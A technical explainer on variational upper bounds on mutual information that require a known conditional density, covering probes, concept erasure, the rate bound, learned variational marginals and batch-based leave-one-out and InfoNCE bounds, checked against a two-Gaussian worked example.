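# Variational upper bounds on mutual information that need a known conditional density

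## What is mutual information, and why is it hard to bound from above?

Mutual information measures how strongly two random variables depend on each other. It is zero when they are independent, and it grows the more that knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Unlike a correlation coefficient, which detects only linear dependence, it detects every kind. Its definition involves the variables' full probability distributions, but researchers usually have only samples. Much practical work therefore relies on bounds, which are computable quantities that provably lie below or above the true value. A variational bound replaces an unavailable distribution with one that the researcher chooses and adjusts to make the bound as tight as possible. There are many variational lower bounds but fewer upper bounds, and most of the upper bounds work only if one particular conditional density is known.

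In machine learning, a neural network turns each input into a vector of numbers, called its representation, and people often want to limit what that vector reveals. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) mentions using upper bounds on mutual information to restrict how much a representation retains about its input and to keep information about protected attributes out of it.

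Below, Z is the representation and S is the source, the variable that Z may contain information about. S is sometimes the whole input X and sometimes a concept label C, such as gender in a collection of biographies, which takes a few values.

### Entropy, divergence and mutual information

Entropy is the uncertainty in a variable before anyone observes anything. For a label C with probabilities p(c) it is

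$$H(C) = -\sum_c p(c)\,\ln p(c).$$

Entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. A label with two equally likely values has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.693 nats, which equals one bit. If the split is 90 to 10 instead, the entropy is 0.325 nats, and if the label never varies, it is zero. The conditional entropy H(C|Z) is the average uncertainty about C that remains after seeing Z.

A representation is usually a vector of real numbers, so densities take over from probabilities: p(z) is the probability per unit of volume around the point z. The conditional density p(z|s) describes the spread of Z among cases that share the source value s. The marginal density p(z) describes Z over all cases together. It is the average of the conditional densities, each weighted by how common its source value is:

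$$p(z) = \int p(s)\,p(z|s)\,ds,$$

with a sum instead of the integral when S is a label. The entropy formula carries over to densities under the name of differential entropy, h(Z), but it loses some of its meaning on the way. It changes if somebody merely rescales Z, and it can be negative.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly one distribution q stands in for another, p:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \mathbb{E}_{p}\left[\ln \frac{p(z)}{q(z)}\right].$$

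The symbol E stands for an average, here over draws from p. The divergence is never negative, is zero only when p and q are the same distribution, and is generally not symmetric. For two normal distributions with variance 1 and means of +1 and −1, it is 2 nats. Many of the bounds in this field come from writing an exact identity that contains a KL term and then dropping that term, since its sign is certain.

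Mutual information is itself a KL divergence. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, start from this form, which compares the joint density of S and Z with the density the pair would have if the two were independent:

$$I(S;Z) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(s,z)\,\|\,p(s)\,p(z)\big).$$

The joint density factorises in two ways, as p(s)p(z|s) or as p(z)p(s|z), and each gives its own expression for the same number:

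$$I(S;Z) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{p(z|s)}{p(z)}\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{p(s|z)}{p(s)}\right].$$

The mutual information between a source S and its representation Z can be written in two ways. The first compares how likely the representation is given its source with how likely it is overall. The second compares how likely the source is given Z with how likely it is overall. When the source is a concept label C, the second expression equals H(C) − H(C|Z), the uncertainty about the concept that Z removes. The two expressions are equal but require different densities, so the bounds a researcher can compute depend on which densities are available.

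We will need two properties of mutual information later. Invertible transformations of Z, such as rescaling, leave I(S;Z) unchanged, although they can change the differential entropy of Z. Processing also never adds information, so if a network computes Z from X without separate access to C, I(C;Z) cannot exceed I(X;Z).

### What it takes for a density to be "known"

It is easy to run together three abilities here: drawing samples from a density, evaluating it at a given point, and integrating it.

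Being able to sample from a distribution is different from being able to evaluate its probabilities. In *On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions*, Kearns, Mansour and colleagues (1994) studied what it takes to learn a distribution from independent draws. According to Naor's *Evaluation May Be Easier Than Generation*, they distinguished learning a generator, which produces samples, from learning an evaluator, which returns the probability of a given point, and found a case where only the generator is feasible. Naor adds a class of distributions for which only the evaluator is feasible.

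A neural network that turns random noise into samples is a common example of the first case. It can generate any number of samples, but the density of its output at a given point is harder to compute because it depends on all the noise vectors that the network maps to that point. *Learning in Implicit Generative Models* (2016) uses the term "implicit" for models that consist only of such a sampling procedure, and "prescribed" for models with an explicit formula for the density.

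Even a formula for the density may not be enough to calculate mutual information. Li and Malik (2018), in *Implicit Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, point out that the formula of a prescribed model often leaves out a normalising constant, the factor that makes the total probability equal 1. This constant is generally intractable to compute because it involves an integral over the whole space. Leaving it out shifts the mutual information by an unknown amount, since the constant is a factor inside the logarithm.

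A density is "known" or "tractable" if one can compute its value, correctly normalised, at any point. The standard example is a stochastic encoder, a network that outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution and then draws Z from it. Here p(z|x) has a standard formula, but the marginal p(z) still cannot be computed, because it averages that formula over every input that could occur. Poole and colleagues describe this case by calling the conditional density known and the marginal intractable.

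### The two-Gaussian test case

We will check each bound on a small example in which every quantity can be computed. Let C be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let Z be C plus standard normal noise. The two conditional densities of Z given C are then bell curves of variance 1 centred on +1 and −1, and the marginal density of Z is their average.

Suppose C is +1. Dividing the conditional density by the marginal and taking the logarithm gives

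$$\ln\frac{p(z|c)}{p(z)} = z - \ln\cosh z.$$

At z = 1 this is 0.566 nats. At z = 0, where both values of C are equally plausible, it is zero. At z = −1, where the noise has made the observation misleading, it is −1.434. However large z becomes, the expression stays below ln 2. Averaging over z = 1 + N, with N the noise, gives the mutual information, and by symmetry the case C = −1 gives the same figure:

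$$I(C;Z) = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\cosh(1+N)\right] \approx 0.337 \text{ nats}.$$

The mutual information is 0.486 bits. In *Mutual Information and Minimum Mean-square Error in Gaussian Channels*, Guo, Shamai and Verdú give a formula for a ±1 signal at any noise level, and the formula used here is the special case where the signal-to-noise ratio is 1. H(C) is 0.693 nats and H(C|Z) is 0.356 nats, so Z removes a little under half of the uncertainty about C. Guessing C from the sign of Z is right 84 per cent of the time, and no other rule does better.

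This example is unrealistically easy: the source has only two values, so the marginal is a sum of two terms and no bound is needed. But that lets us compute a bound as if the marginal were unavailable and compare it with the true value.

### Why a probe gives only a lower bound

The usual way to find out whether a representation contains a concept is to train a classifier, called a probe, to predict C from Z. The probe outputs a probability q(c|z) for each value of the label, and its cross-entropy is the average of −ln q(c|z) over the true labels. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, work out what this number has to do with mutual information. Multiplying and dividing by q inside the logarithm splits the cross-entropy in two:

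$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\ln q(c|z)\right] = H(C|Z) + \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(c|z)\,\|\,q(c|z)\big)\right].$$

The second term is the probe's error, measured as the average KL divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's. It cannot be negative, so the cross-entropy is at least H(C|Z), and subtracting the cross-entropy from H(C) gives at most I(C;Z). The gap is exactly this KL divergence.

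In the two-Gaussian test case the true probability that C is +1 is 1/(1 + e^(−2z)). Four probes, all applied to the same representation, give four different lower bounds:

| Probe's probability that C = +1 | Cross-entropy (nats) | Lower bound on I(C;Z) |
|---|---|---|
| The true one, 1/(1 + e^(−2z)) | 0.356 | 0.337 |
| 84% if z is positive, 16% if not | 0.437 | 0.256 |
| Overconfident, 1/(1 + e^(−10z)) | 0.873 | −0.180 |
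| 50% whatever z is | 0.693 | 0 |

The overconfident probe makes the same guesses as the first two, so it is just as accurate, but its bound is looser than the one from a constant. All four bounds are valid, but only the first is tight. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that one should always use the best-performing probe available, despite a common preference for simple ones. *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2023) makes the related point that a linear probe underestimates the true mutual information because its capacity is limited.

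Even the lower bound depends on an average over the whole population, so the cross-entropy has to be estimated on data the probe did not train on. A large probe can memorise its training labels and reach a cross-entropy of nearly zero on them, even if Z contains no information about the labels.

### Why erasure calls for an upper bound

A lower bound is the right tool for showing that a concept is present. Concept erasure has the opposite aim, editing a representation so that a concept such as gender or race can't be recovered from it, while leaving as much of the rest as possible intact. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) defines perfect erasure as I(C;Z) = 0 and a relaxed version in which a small amount of information remains. *MUtE* (2026) states the condition for perfect erasure in terms of densities, requiring the distribution of Z after erasure to be identical for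 every value of the concept.

Establishing either version requires a small upper bound on I(C;Z). A probe that performs at chance cannot provide one, because it gives only a lower bound of zero, which is consistent with any mutual information from zero to H(C).

LEACE, a widely used erasure method, provably removes everything a linear probe could use. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) applied LEACE to 13 language models and three concepts, then trained a new nonlinear probe on the result. On average, the new probe was still 18 to 19 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common label. The strongest method proposed in the paper brought the same kind of probe down to chance in 35 of the 39 settings, under the paper's loosest limit on damage to other information. But the probe was a network with 128 hidden units, and the paper describes its figures as measurements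 under a fixed protocol, not guarantees that the concept is unrecoverable.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) write in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* that nonlinear methods leave it uncertain whether the concept is gone or just harder to recover. They prove that their method erases perfectly if its output is independent of the concept and, together with the concept, allows perfect reconstruction of the input. Training does not guarantee that independence, so they too check for it with probes and statistical tests on held-out data.

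An upper bound on I(C;Z) would limit the accuracy of all probes at once. If I(C;Z) is at most 0.01 nats for a concept with two equally common values, then by Fano's inequality, which relates conditional entropy to error rate, no classifier can predict C from Z with more than about 57 per cent accuracy.

The mutual information I(C;Z) = H(C) − H(C|Z) is always at most H(C), because the conditional entropy of a label cannot be negative. In the two-Gaussian test case, this trivial bound is 0.693 nats, while the true value is 0.337. The bound holds for any representation, including one that contains the label, so it is not evidence of erasure. A useful upper bound has to be lower than H(C). This is a demanding standard for a concept with two values, since a bound of 5 nats might be very good for a high-dimensional input but is useless here.

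### Why samples alone do not give one

*On the Estimation of Information Measures of Continuous Distributions* (Pichler, Piantanida and Koliander, 2020) gives a construction showing that no procedure can extract a better upper bound from the samples alone without assuming something about the distribution.

Suppose the representation is a number drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The interval is divided into a billion equal bins, and a fixed table gives each bin a label, + or −, chosen by one coin toss per bin. The label is then a function of the representation, so the mutual information is at its maximum, H(C). In a sample of 1,000 points, the chance that any two land in the same bin is about 1 in 2,000. If none do, each label in the sample comes from a separate coin toss, and over the random choice of table, the data look exactly like data in which label and representation are independent.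 An estimator that correctly returns a value near zero for independent data must therefore also do so for at least some of the tables, where the true mutual information is nearly 0.693 nats.

The same reasoning applies to upper bounds. A procedure that gave a valid upper bound for every distribution would have to return about 0.693 on data from the tables. It would then have to return about 0.693 on independent data too, so it could never improve on the trivial bound.

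Lower bounds also have a statistical limit, but it is not a problem here. McAllester and Stratos (2018) prove in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that a high-confidence lower bound valid for all distributions cannot exceed roughly 2 ln N + 5 nats with N samples. With 50 samples, the limit is already almost 13 nats, far more than a two-valued label can carry.

McAllester and Stratos also examine a workaround. Mutual information is the difference of two entropies, h(Z) − h(Z|S), and a fitted model's cross-entropy bounds each of them from above. Subtracting one overestimate from another gives a result that may be too high or too low. They recommend the difference as an estimator that can do well in practice, but state that it is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

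Each case lacks information from outside the sample. Pichler and colleagues show that smoothness assumptions can provide it. If the density is confined to a known bounded region and changes no faster than a known rate, it is possible to put error bars on entropy. But no amount of data can confirm such an assumption. A conditional density known from the encoder's design is more reliable outside information. It makes the second of the two entropies exact, so the only remaining error is an overestimate of the first.

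## How does a known conditional density give an upper bound?

If the conditional density p(z|s) is known, the marginal p(z) is the only unknown density in the formula for I(S;Z). The standard upper bound replaces p(z) with a variational marginal q(z), a density the researcher picks because it is easy to evaluate. The result is an upper bound for any q(z), though a bad choice makes it loose.

### Deriving the bound

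Start from the definition of mutual information, and multiply and divide by q(z) inside the logarithm:

$$I(S;Z) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{p(z|s)}{p(z)}\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\left(\frac{p(z|s)}{q(z)}\cdot\frac{q(z)}{p(z)}\right)\right].$$

The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the average splits in two:

$$I(S;Z) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{p(z|s)}{q(z)}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{p(z)}{q(z)}\right].$$

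In the first term, fix a source value s and average over the representations it produces. That gives the KL divergence from p(z|s) to q(z), which we then average over s. The second term does not involve s at all, so it is an average over p(z) alone, and that is a KL divergence too:

$$I(S;Z) = \mathbb{E}_{p(s)}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p(z|s)\,\|\,q(z))\big] - \mathrm{KL}(p(z)\,\|\,q(z)).$$

This is still an exact identity, which *Hierarchical VAE with a Diffusion-based VampPrior* (2024) credits to Hoffman and Johnson (2016). The last term contains the unknown p(z), so we cannot compute it, but a KL divergence is never negative. Dropping it can only raise the result:

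$$I(S;Z) \le R = \mathbb{E}_{p(s)}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p(z|s)\,\|\,q(z))\big].$$

R, called the rate, exceeds the mutual information by KL(p(z)‖q(z)), so the bound is tight only when q(z) is the true marginal p(z).

The proof holds for any normalised q. It fails without normalisation, because doubling q everywhere would lower the expression by ln 2 (0.693 nats), possibly below the true mutual information. The numerator must also be the true conditional density p(z|s). Replacing it with a fitted density r(z|s) lowers the expression by the average of KL(p(z|s)‖r(z|s)), so the result may no longer be an upper bound.

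Finally, q has to be the same density for every source value. *Rethinking the Information Bottleneck* (2026) shows what happens otherwise. Alongside the ordinary rate, it uses a second penalty in which q depends on a condition C derived from the task label. The second penalty bounds I(X;Z|C), the information about the input that remains within each group of inputs sharing a value of C. If Z depends on C only through X, then

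$$I(X;Z) = I(C;Z) + I(X;Z|C),$$

so the second penalty does not charge for information about C. That suits a classifier that needs C, but it would be the wrong penalty for erasing C.

### Gaussian encoders and the test case

For a stochastic encoder with independent normal noise in each coordinate of Z, the rate has a simple formula. Write μ and σ for the mean and standard deviation of a coordinate. If q is the standard normal distribution N(0, I), the divergence for one input x is

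$$\mathrm{KL}(p(z|x)\,\|\,q(z)) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_j\left(\mu_j(x)^2 + \sigma_j(x)^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_j(x)^2\right).$$

A coordinate with mean 0 and variance 1 for every input is pure noise and adds nothing. Moving its mean to 3 for some input adds 4.5 nats for that input. Keeping the mean at 0 but reducing the standard deviation to 0.01 adds about 4.1 nats, and this amount grows without limit as the standard deviation approaches 0. The average of this formula over a sample of inputs is an unbiased estimate of the rate.

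In the two-Gaussian test case, the source is the label C, the mean is +1 or −1, and the standard deviation is 1. With a standard normal q, the formula gives ½(1 + 1 − 1 − 0) = 0.5 nats. For a normal q with mean 0 and variance v, it becomes

$$R = \frac{1}{2}\left(\ln v + \frac{2}{v} - 1\right),$$

which is smallest at v = 2, the variance of Z. The table compares five choices, writing N(m, v) for a normal distribution with mean m and variance v.

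| Variational marginal q(z) | Rate (nats) | Gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| N(0, 1) | 0.500 | 0.163 |
| N(0, 2) | 0.347 | 0.010 |
| N(0, 10) | 0.751 | 0.414 |
| N(1, 1), the density for C = +1 alone | 1.000 | 0.663 |
| Equal mixture of N(1, 1) and N(−1, 1), the true marginal | 0.337 | 0 |

All five rates are valid upper bounds, but the third and fourth are worse than the trivial bound of 0.693 nats.

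N(0, 2) does well here because the two bell curves overlap so much that their average is nearly a single bell curve. If C were +3 or −3 instead, the best normal q would be N(0, 10), with a rate of ½ ln 10, or 1.151 nats. This again exceeds the entropy of C, as does the rate for any pair of values further out than ±√3. So a single normal q fails when a concept splits the representation into two clear clusters.

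A fixed q also makes the rate depend on the scale of Z. Dividing Z by √2 leaves I(C;Z) unchanged, but the rate under N(0, 1) falls from 0.5 to 0.347 nats because the rescaled Z has variance 1. An encoder trained to lower its rate can therefore do so partly by rescaling its output, without discarding information.

### Where the bound came from

Poole and colleagues credit the upper bound to Barber and Agakov's *The IM Algorithm* (2003). That paper derives only a lower bound, the one a probe gives, which suits its aim of maximising the information sent through a noisy channel. But it does point out that the entropy of the channel's output is hard to compute, because the output distribution is a mixture over all inputs. Applying the same KL inequality to that entropy avoids this difficulty and gives the upper bound.

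The bound entered deep learning with Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*. The information bottleneck, which Tishby and colleagues proposed in 1999, looks for a representation that predicts a label Y while retaining little about the input X. It maximises

$$I(Z;Y) - \beta\, I(X;Z),$$

where β sets the price of each nat retained. Neither term is computable for a typical deep network. Alemi and colleagues bounded the first from below with a classifier and the second from above with the rate. Since the second term has a minus sign, the two bounds together give a lower bound on the whole objective, which a network can then be trained to maximise. They fixed q at N(0, I) and left richer choices to future work.

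They wanted to make classifiers generalise better and resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, their network's error rate was 1.13 per cent, against 1.38 per cent for an ordinary network. On ImageNet, about a million photographs in 1,000 classes, they trained a stochastic layer on features from an existing network. With the penalty on, the resulting network reached 80.12 per cent accuracy at a rate of about 45 bits per image. With β set to zero, accuracy was 78.87 per cent and the rate was over 10,000 bits. One attack was designed to make the networks label 30 photographs as soccer balls. It succeeded on all 30 photographs with the ordinary networks and on 17 with the bottleneck network.

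The 45 bits are an upper bound, so the true mutual information may be lower. Because processing cannot add information, 45 bits is also an upper bound on the layer's information about any concept that affects the layer only through the image. But for a concept with two equally common values, the trivial bound of one bit is far lower.

The name "rate" comes from a second paper, Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*. It is about variational autoencoders (VAEs), which pair a stochastic encoder with a decoder that reconstructs the input from the code. The usual VAE training loss is the reconstruction error, or distortion D, plus a KL term, and that KL term is R. In data compression, R is the average extra length of a message that transmits samples from the encoder using a code designed for q. The paper puts the mutual information between two computable quantities, apart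 from the entropy H(X) of the data:

$$H(X) - D \le I(X;Z) \le R.$$

One experiment in the paper used the upper bound to show that a VAE's code contained almost no information about the data. The researchers generated the data from a hidden variable that shared 0.5 nats of information with the observations, and trained the VAE in the usual way. It reproduced the data distribution almost perfectly, but its rate, which is the upper bound, was 0.0002 nats. When they trained the same model towards a rate of 0.5 nats, it recovered the hidden variable.

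### Choosing the variational marginal

A more flexible q can bring the rate closer to the mutual information, but it costs more to evaluate and train.

| Variational marginal | What remains in the gap | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed standard normal | Any difference between p(z) and a standard normal | Exact formula, nothing to train |
| Learned normal with independent coordinates | Clusters, skew and correlations between coordinates | Exact formula, two parameters per coordinate |
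| Learned mixture of K components | Whatever the K components fail to cover | K density evaluations for each z |
| Normalising flow | Whatever the trained network fails to fit | A pass through a network for each z |
| Average of p(z\|x) over all N training inputs | The difference between the training set and the population | N density evaluations for each z |

For the last three, the KL divergence generally has no exact formula. It can be estimated by drawing z from the encoder and averaging ln p(z|x) − ln q(z), which adds sampling noise but no systematic error. A trained q should also be evaluated on inputs that were not used to train it. In the last row, for example, the estimate on the training inputs cannot exceed ln N, however much information Z contains.

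Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*, object to both ends of this range. They say a fixed standard normal gives estimates with a high bias, while learning a good q is a density-estimation problem that becomes hard when Z has many dimensions. The first problem also affects training, because minimising the rate minimises the mutual information plus the gap, which pushes the encoder to match its marginal to q as well as to discard information. *Why Self-Supervised Encoders Want to Be Normal* (2026) calls this an uncontrolled regularisation. Citing earlier work by Tschannen and colleagues, it warns that improvements from the variational information bottleneck are hard to attribute to compression. The same applies to the ImageNet result above, which shows that the penalty helped but not which part of it did.

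The best-known learned mixture is the VampPrior, from Tomczak and Welling (2017), in *VAE with a VampPrior*. The ideal q is the average of the encoder's densities over all inputs, but summing over the whole training set at every step is too expensive and risks overfitting. Tomczak and Welling average over K artificial inputs instead, and train those inputs along with the network:

$$q(z) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p(z|u_k).$$

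They used 500 of these pseudo-inputs on most datasets and 1,000 on one. On a version of MNIST, replacing the standard normal with the VampPrior raised the log-likelihood of test images from −88.56 to −85.57 nats for a simple VAE. Using randomly chosen training images as the pseudo-inputs helped only slightly. These figures show that the whole model improved, but they do not measure the gap.

Stirn, Rajagopal and colleagues (2026), in *VampPrior Unleashed*, do estimate the gap, and they identify a weakness in the VampPrior. Each of its components is as narrow as the encoder's output for a single input, yet a limited number of components must cover the whole marginal. This pushes the encoder to add more noise. To address this, they let each component have its own trainable width. With ten or more components, the rate fell by roughly 0.8 to 1.7 nats, and the gap was smaller in all 36 configurations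 they compared on two image datasets. They retrained the encoder each time, so some of the fall in the rate could reflect a change in the information, and the gap measurements are better evidence that the wider components fit the marginal more closely.

These improvements are small compared with the gaps that can occur at high rates. Alemi and colleagues (2017) trained 12 types of VAE with three kinds of q: a fixed standard normal, a VampPrior, and a normalising flow, which passes normal noise through invertible functions so that the density of the result remains computable. Across 209 runs on MNIST, they found no systematic advantage for the more complex marginals. One run with a VampPrior had a rate of 156 nats. The pixels in this dataset are either black or white, so the information in a code cannot exceed the entropy of the images, which they estimate to be at most 80.2 nats. By that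 estimate, the gap was at least 75 nats. They attribute the poor results at high rates to marginals that were not powerful enough.

### Uses in 2026

Researchers still use the bound mostly as a penalty during training, often with a simple q. *Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics* (2026) uses a standard normal q to limit the complexity of a code learned from experimental data. *From Verbatim to Gist* (2026) applies the bound to the memory of agents that process long videos. In interpretability research, *IBCircuit* (2026) uses it to search for circuits, the parts of a language model responsible for a particular task, by penalising the information that a candidate circuit retains from the full model.

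*VIB-AVSR* (2026) applies the bound inside a speech recogniser built on a language model. A small added network compresses the hidden states for audio at a given layer, and q is a learned normal distribution with independent coordinates. Because the conditional density belongs to the added network, the bound applies to the information about the input hidden state in the compressed output, not to the information about the audio in the original hidden state.

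In image compression, the rate keeps its original meaning, message length. *Noise-Regularized Training for Learned Image Compression* (2026) adds noise to an image before encoding it and trains the decoder to restore the clean version. The rate then bounds the code's information about the noisy image, and therefore its information about the clean one.

A more elaborate example is *Unified Latents (UL)* (Heek, Hoogeboom and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, which compresses images into codes for an image generator. Its encoder computes a deterministic vector and adds normal noise with a fixed standard deviation of about 0.08, so the conditional density is known. The distribution q is a trained diffusion model, which generates data by removing noise step by step. A further inequality bounds the KL divergence by a weighted sum of the model's denoising errors, so computing the bound doesn't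 require evaluating q.

This second inequality holds only with one weighting of the noise levels. Image generators usually give some levels less weight because this improves the pictures, but then the encoder could store information at those levels and the rate would be too low. Heek and colleagues therefore keep the required weighting while they train the encoder. They found that the resulting diffusion model generates poor samples, so they train a second one with the usual weighting to produce the images.

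### When the marginal is a finite sum

All this work on q is unnecessary if the source is a label with a few values and the density p(z|c) is known for each of them. The marginal is then a short sum, and substituting it into the definition gives the mutual information itself:

$$I(C;Z) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{p(z|c)}{\sum_{c'} p(c')\,p(z|c')}\right].$$

Averaging the logarithm over sampled pairs estimates I(C;Z) with no gap. In the two-Gaussian test case, 10,000 pairs give a standard error of about 0.006 nats, which is less than the 0.010-nat gap of the best normal q. Small errors in the class frequencies p(c') also have little effect. A mixture with the wrong weights is still a normalised density, so the formula becomes a rate again and is slightly too high on average.

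A variational marginal is necessary when the source is an input with very many possible values. For the ImageNet encoder, even approximating the marginal from the training set would take about a million density evaluations in 1,024 dimensions for every z.

The two cases differ in which density has to be known. A stochastic encoder provides p(z|x), the density of the representation given one input. The finite sum needs p(z|c), the density given a concept, which is an average over every input that has that concept:

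$$p(z|c) = \mathbb{E}_{p(x|c)}\big[p(z|x)\big].$$

This average is as hard to compute as the marginal was. So knowing the encoder's density gives an upper bound on I(X;Z), but it does not make the sum over labels computable.

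## Can a batch of samples replace the marginal?

The ideal variational marginal averages the conditional densities over all inputs, which takes too much computation to do for every representation. Averaging over only the inputs in the current batch takes less computation and gives an upper bound with no q to design or train. This bound works well when the mutual information is small, but the batch size it requires grows exponentially with the mutual information.

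### Leaving one sample out

Take K pairs of source and representation, drawn independently of one another. For pair i, Poole and colleagues build the variational marginal from the other K − 1 sources:

$$q_i(z) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i} p(z|s_j).$$

Using this in the rate gives the leave-one-out bound:

$$I(S;Z) \le U_K = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\ln\frac{p(z_i|s_i)}{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i} p(z_i|s_j)}\right].$$

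To prove it, hold the other sources fixed. Then q_i is an average of normalised densities, so it is itself normalised, and it does not depend on s_i or z_i. It is therefore a legitimate variational marginal, and the rate computed with it is at least I(S;Z). This is true whatever the other sources are, so it remains true after averaging over them. The gap is the same KL divergence as before, now averaged over batches:

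$$U_K - I(S;Z) = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(p(z)\,\|\,q_i(z))\right].$$

A larger batch brings q_i closer to the true marginal, so the bound tightens as K grows. The encoder processes each input only once, but the density of each representation must be evaluated given every other input, which takes about K² evaluations in total.

### Putting the sample's own density back

Suppose the average in the denominator runs over all K sources, including s_i. The bound then changes direction:

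$$I(S;Z) \ge L_K = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\ln\frac{p(z_i|s_i)}{m(z_i)}\right], \qquad m(z) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} p(z|s_j).$$

The representation z_i came from the density p(z|s_i), so this density tends to be high at z_i. Including it makes the average too high there, and the log ratio too low.

The proof uses a symmetry. Subtracting L_K from the mutual information leaves the average of ln(m(z)/p(z)). Given the K sources in the batch, each of them is equally likely to have produced z, so z follows the density m. The difference is therefore a KL divergence too, with its arguments in the opposite order:

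$$I(S;Z) - L_K = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(m(z)\,\|\,p(z))\right] \ge 0.$$

Foster, Jankowiak and colleagues (2020) use the same symmetry to prove a more general version in *A Unified Stochastic Gradient Approach to Designing Bayesian-Optimal Experiments*.

L_K is also the average information that z carries about which of the K sources in the batch produced it. There are only K options, so L_K can never exceed ln K. With a batch of 64, L_K is at most 4.16 nats, even if the true mutual information is 100 nats.

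This is the contrastive lower bound, or InfoNCE. Van den Oord and colleagues introduced it in 2018 with a trained scoring function instead of the conditional density. Their derivation relied on an approximation, and Poole and colleagues were the first to prove that InfoNCE is a lower bound. They also showed that the log of the conditional density is an optimal scoring function, so there is no need to train one when that density is known.

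The lower bound is much more robust to a wrong conditional density than the leave-one-out upper bound. Foster and colleagues prove that the lower bound remains valid when any non-negative function, even an unnormalised one, replaces the conditional density, but the upper bound has no such guarantee.

So whether the result can limit what a representation reveals depends on a single term in the denominator. According to Poole and colleagues, some earlier work on disentangled representations, whose coordinates are meant to be independent, minimised batch approximations that were lower bounds. Minimising a lower bound does not guarantee that the true quantity falls.

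### Counting labels in the test case

In the two-Gaussian test case, the source is the label C, and we can compute both bounds by listing the labels a batch might contain. In this example, K = 2 and the sample's own label is +1.

Half the time the other label is also +1. Both densities are then identical, so both log ratios are zero. Otherwise the other label is −1. For the lower bound, the denominator is then the equal mixture of the two bell curves, which is the true marginal, and the average log ratio is 0.337 nats. For the upper bound, the denominator contains only the wrong bell curve. The average log ratio is then the KL divergence between the two curves, which is 2 nats. This gives

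$$L_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.337) = 0.168, \qquad U_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(2) = 1.000.$$

With K = 3, there are two other labels. Both match the sample's own a quarter of the time, they split evenly half the time, and both differ a quarter of the time, so

$$U_3 = \tfrac{1}{4}(0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.337) + \tfrac{1}{4}(2) = 0.668.$$

Larger batches follow the same pattern:

| Batch size K | Lower bound (nats) | Upper bound (nats) |
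|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.168 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 0.229 | 0.668 |
| 5 | 0.276 | 0.458 |
| 101 | 0.334 | 0.340 |
| True value | 0.337 | 0.337 |

At K = 2 the upper bound is worse than the trivial bound of 0.693 nats, and at K = 3 only slightly better. By K = 101 it is closer to the true value than the bound of 0.347 from the best single normal q. The batch average can form two bumps when the marginal has them, which a single normal density cannot do.

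### How large the batch has to be

To find the size of the gap for large K, let r be the density ratio p(z|s)/p(z). If we fix z and draw s from p(s), r averages 1, because the marginal is the average of the conditionals. So the ratio of q_i(z) to p(z) is 1 + δ, where δ is the mean of K − 1 independent errors of the form r − 1. The average of δ is zero, and its variance is the variance of r divided by K − 1.

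The gap is the average of −ln(1 + δ). For small δ, this is approximately −δ + δ²/2. The first term averages to zero, which leaves half the variance of δ. Averaging over z as well gives

$$U_K - I(S;Z) \approx \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\dfrac{p(z|s)}{p(z)}\right] - 1}{2(K-1)},$$

where the expectation is over the joint distribution of s and z. (It starts out as an average of r² over independent s and z, and one factor of r turns the independent distribution into the joint one.) In the test case the numerator is 0.550, so the gap is about 0.275/(K − 1) for large batches. At K = 3 the formula gives 0.138, while the true gap is 0.332, so it should not be trusted for small ones.

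The numerator depends on the distribution, but the mutual information sets a minimum for it. The mutual information is the average of ln r. By Jensen's inequality, the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, so the expected ratio is at least e^I. The leading term of the gap is therefore at least

$$\frac{e^{I}-1}{2(K-1)}.$$

For a mutual information of 10 nats and a gap of 0.1, the batch size K has to be about 110,000. Each extra nat of mutual information multiplies the required batch size by about 2.7.

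The actual requirement can be much higher than this minimum. Poole and colleagues tested their bounds on a source and a representation that each have 20 normally distributed coordinates, with correlation ρ between matching coordinates. The expected ratio here is (1 − ρ²)^(−20), which equals e^(2I), the square of Jensen's minimum. The table shows the batch size at which the leading term falls to 0.1 nats.

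| Mutual information (nats) | Minimum from Jensen's inequality | Correlated normal variables |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 33 |
| 2 | 33 | 270 |
| 5 | 740 | 110,000 |
| 10 | 110,000 | 2.4 billion |

This fits the observation by Poole and colleagues in 2019 that the leave-one-out bound had high bias and high variance when the batch was too small. They concluded that none of the methods they considered could give accurate, low-variance estimates when the mutual information is large and the batch is small.

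The lower bound also needs a large batch. It can come within 0.1 nats of a true value of 10 nats only if ln K is at least 9.9, which takes a batch of about 20,000. The leading term of its gap is the same as the upper bound's, except with K in place of K − 1, so the two bounds eventually approach the true value at the same rate.

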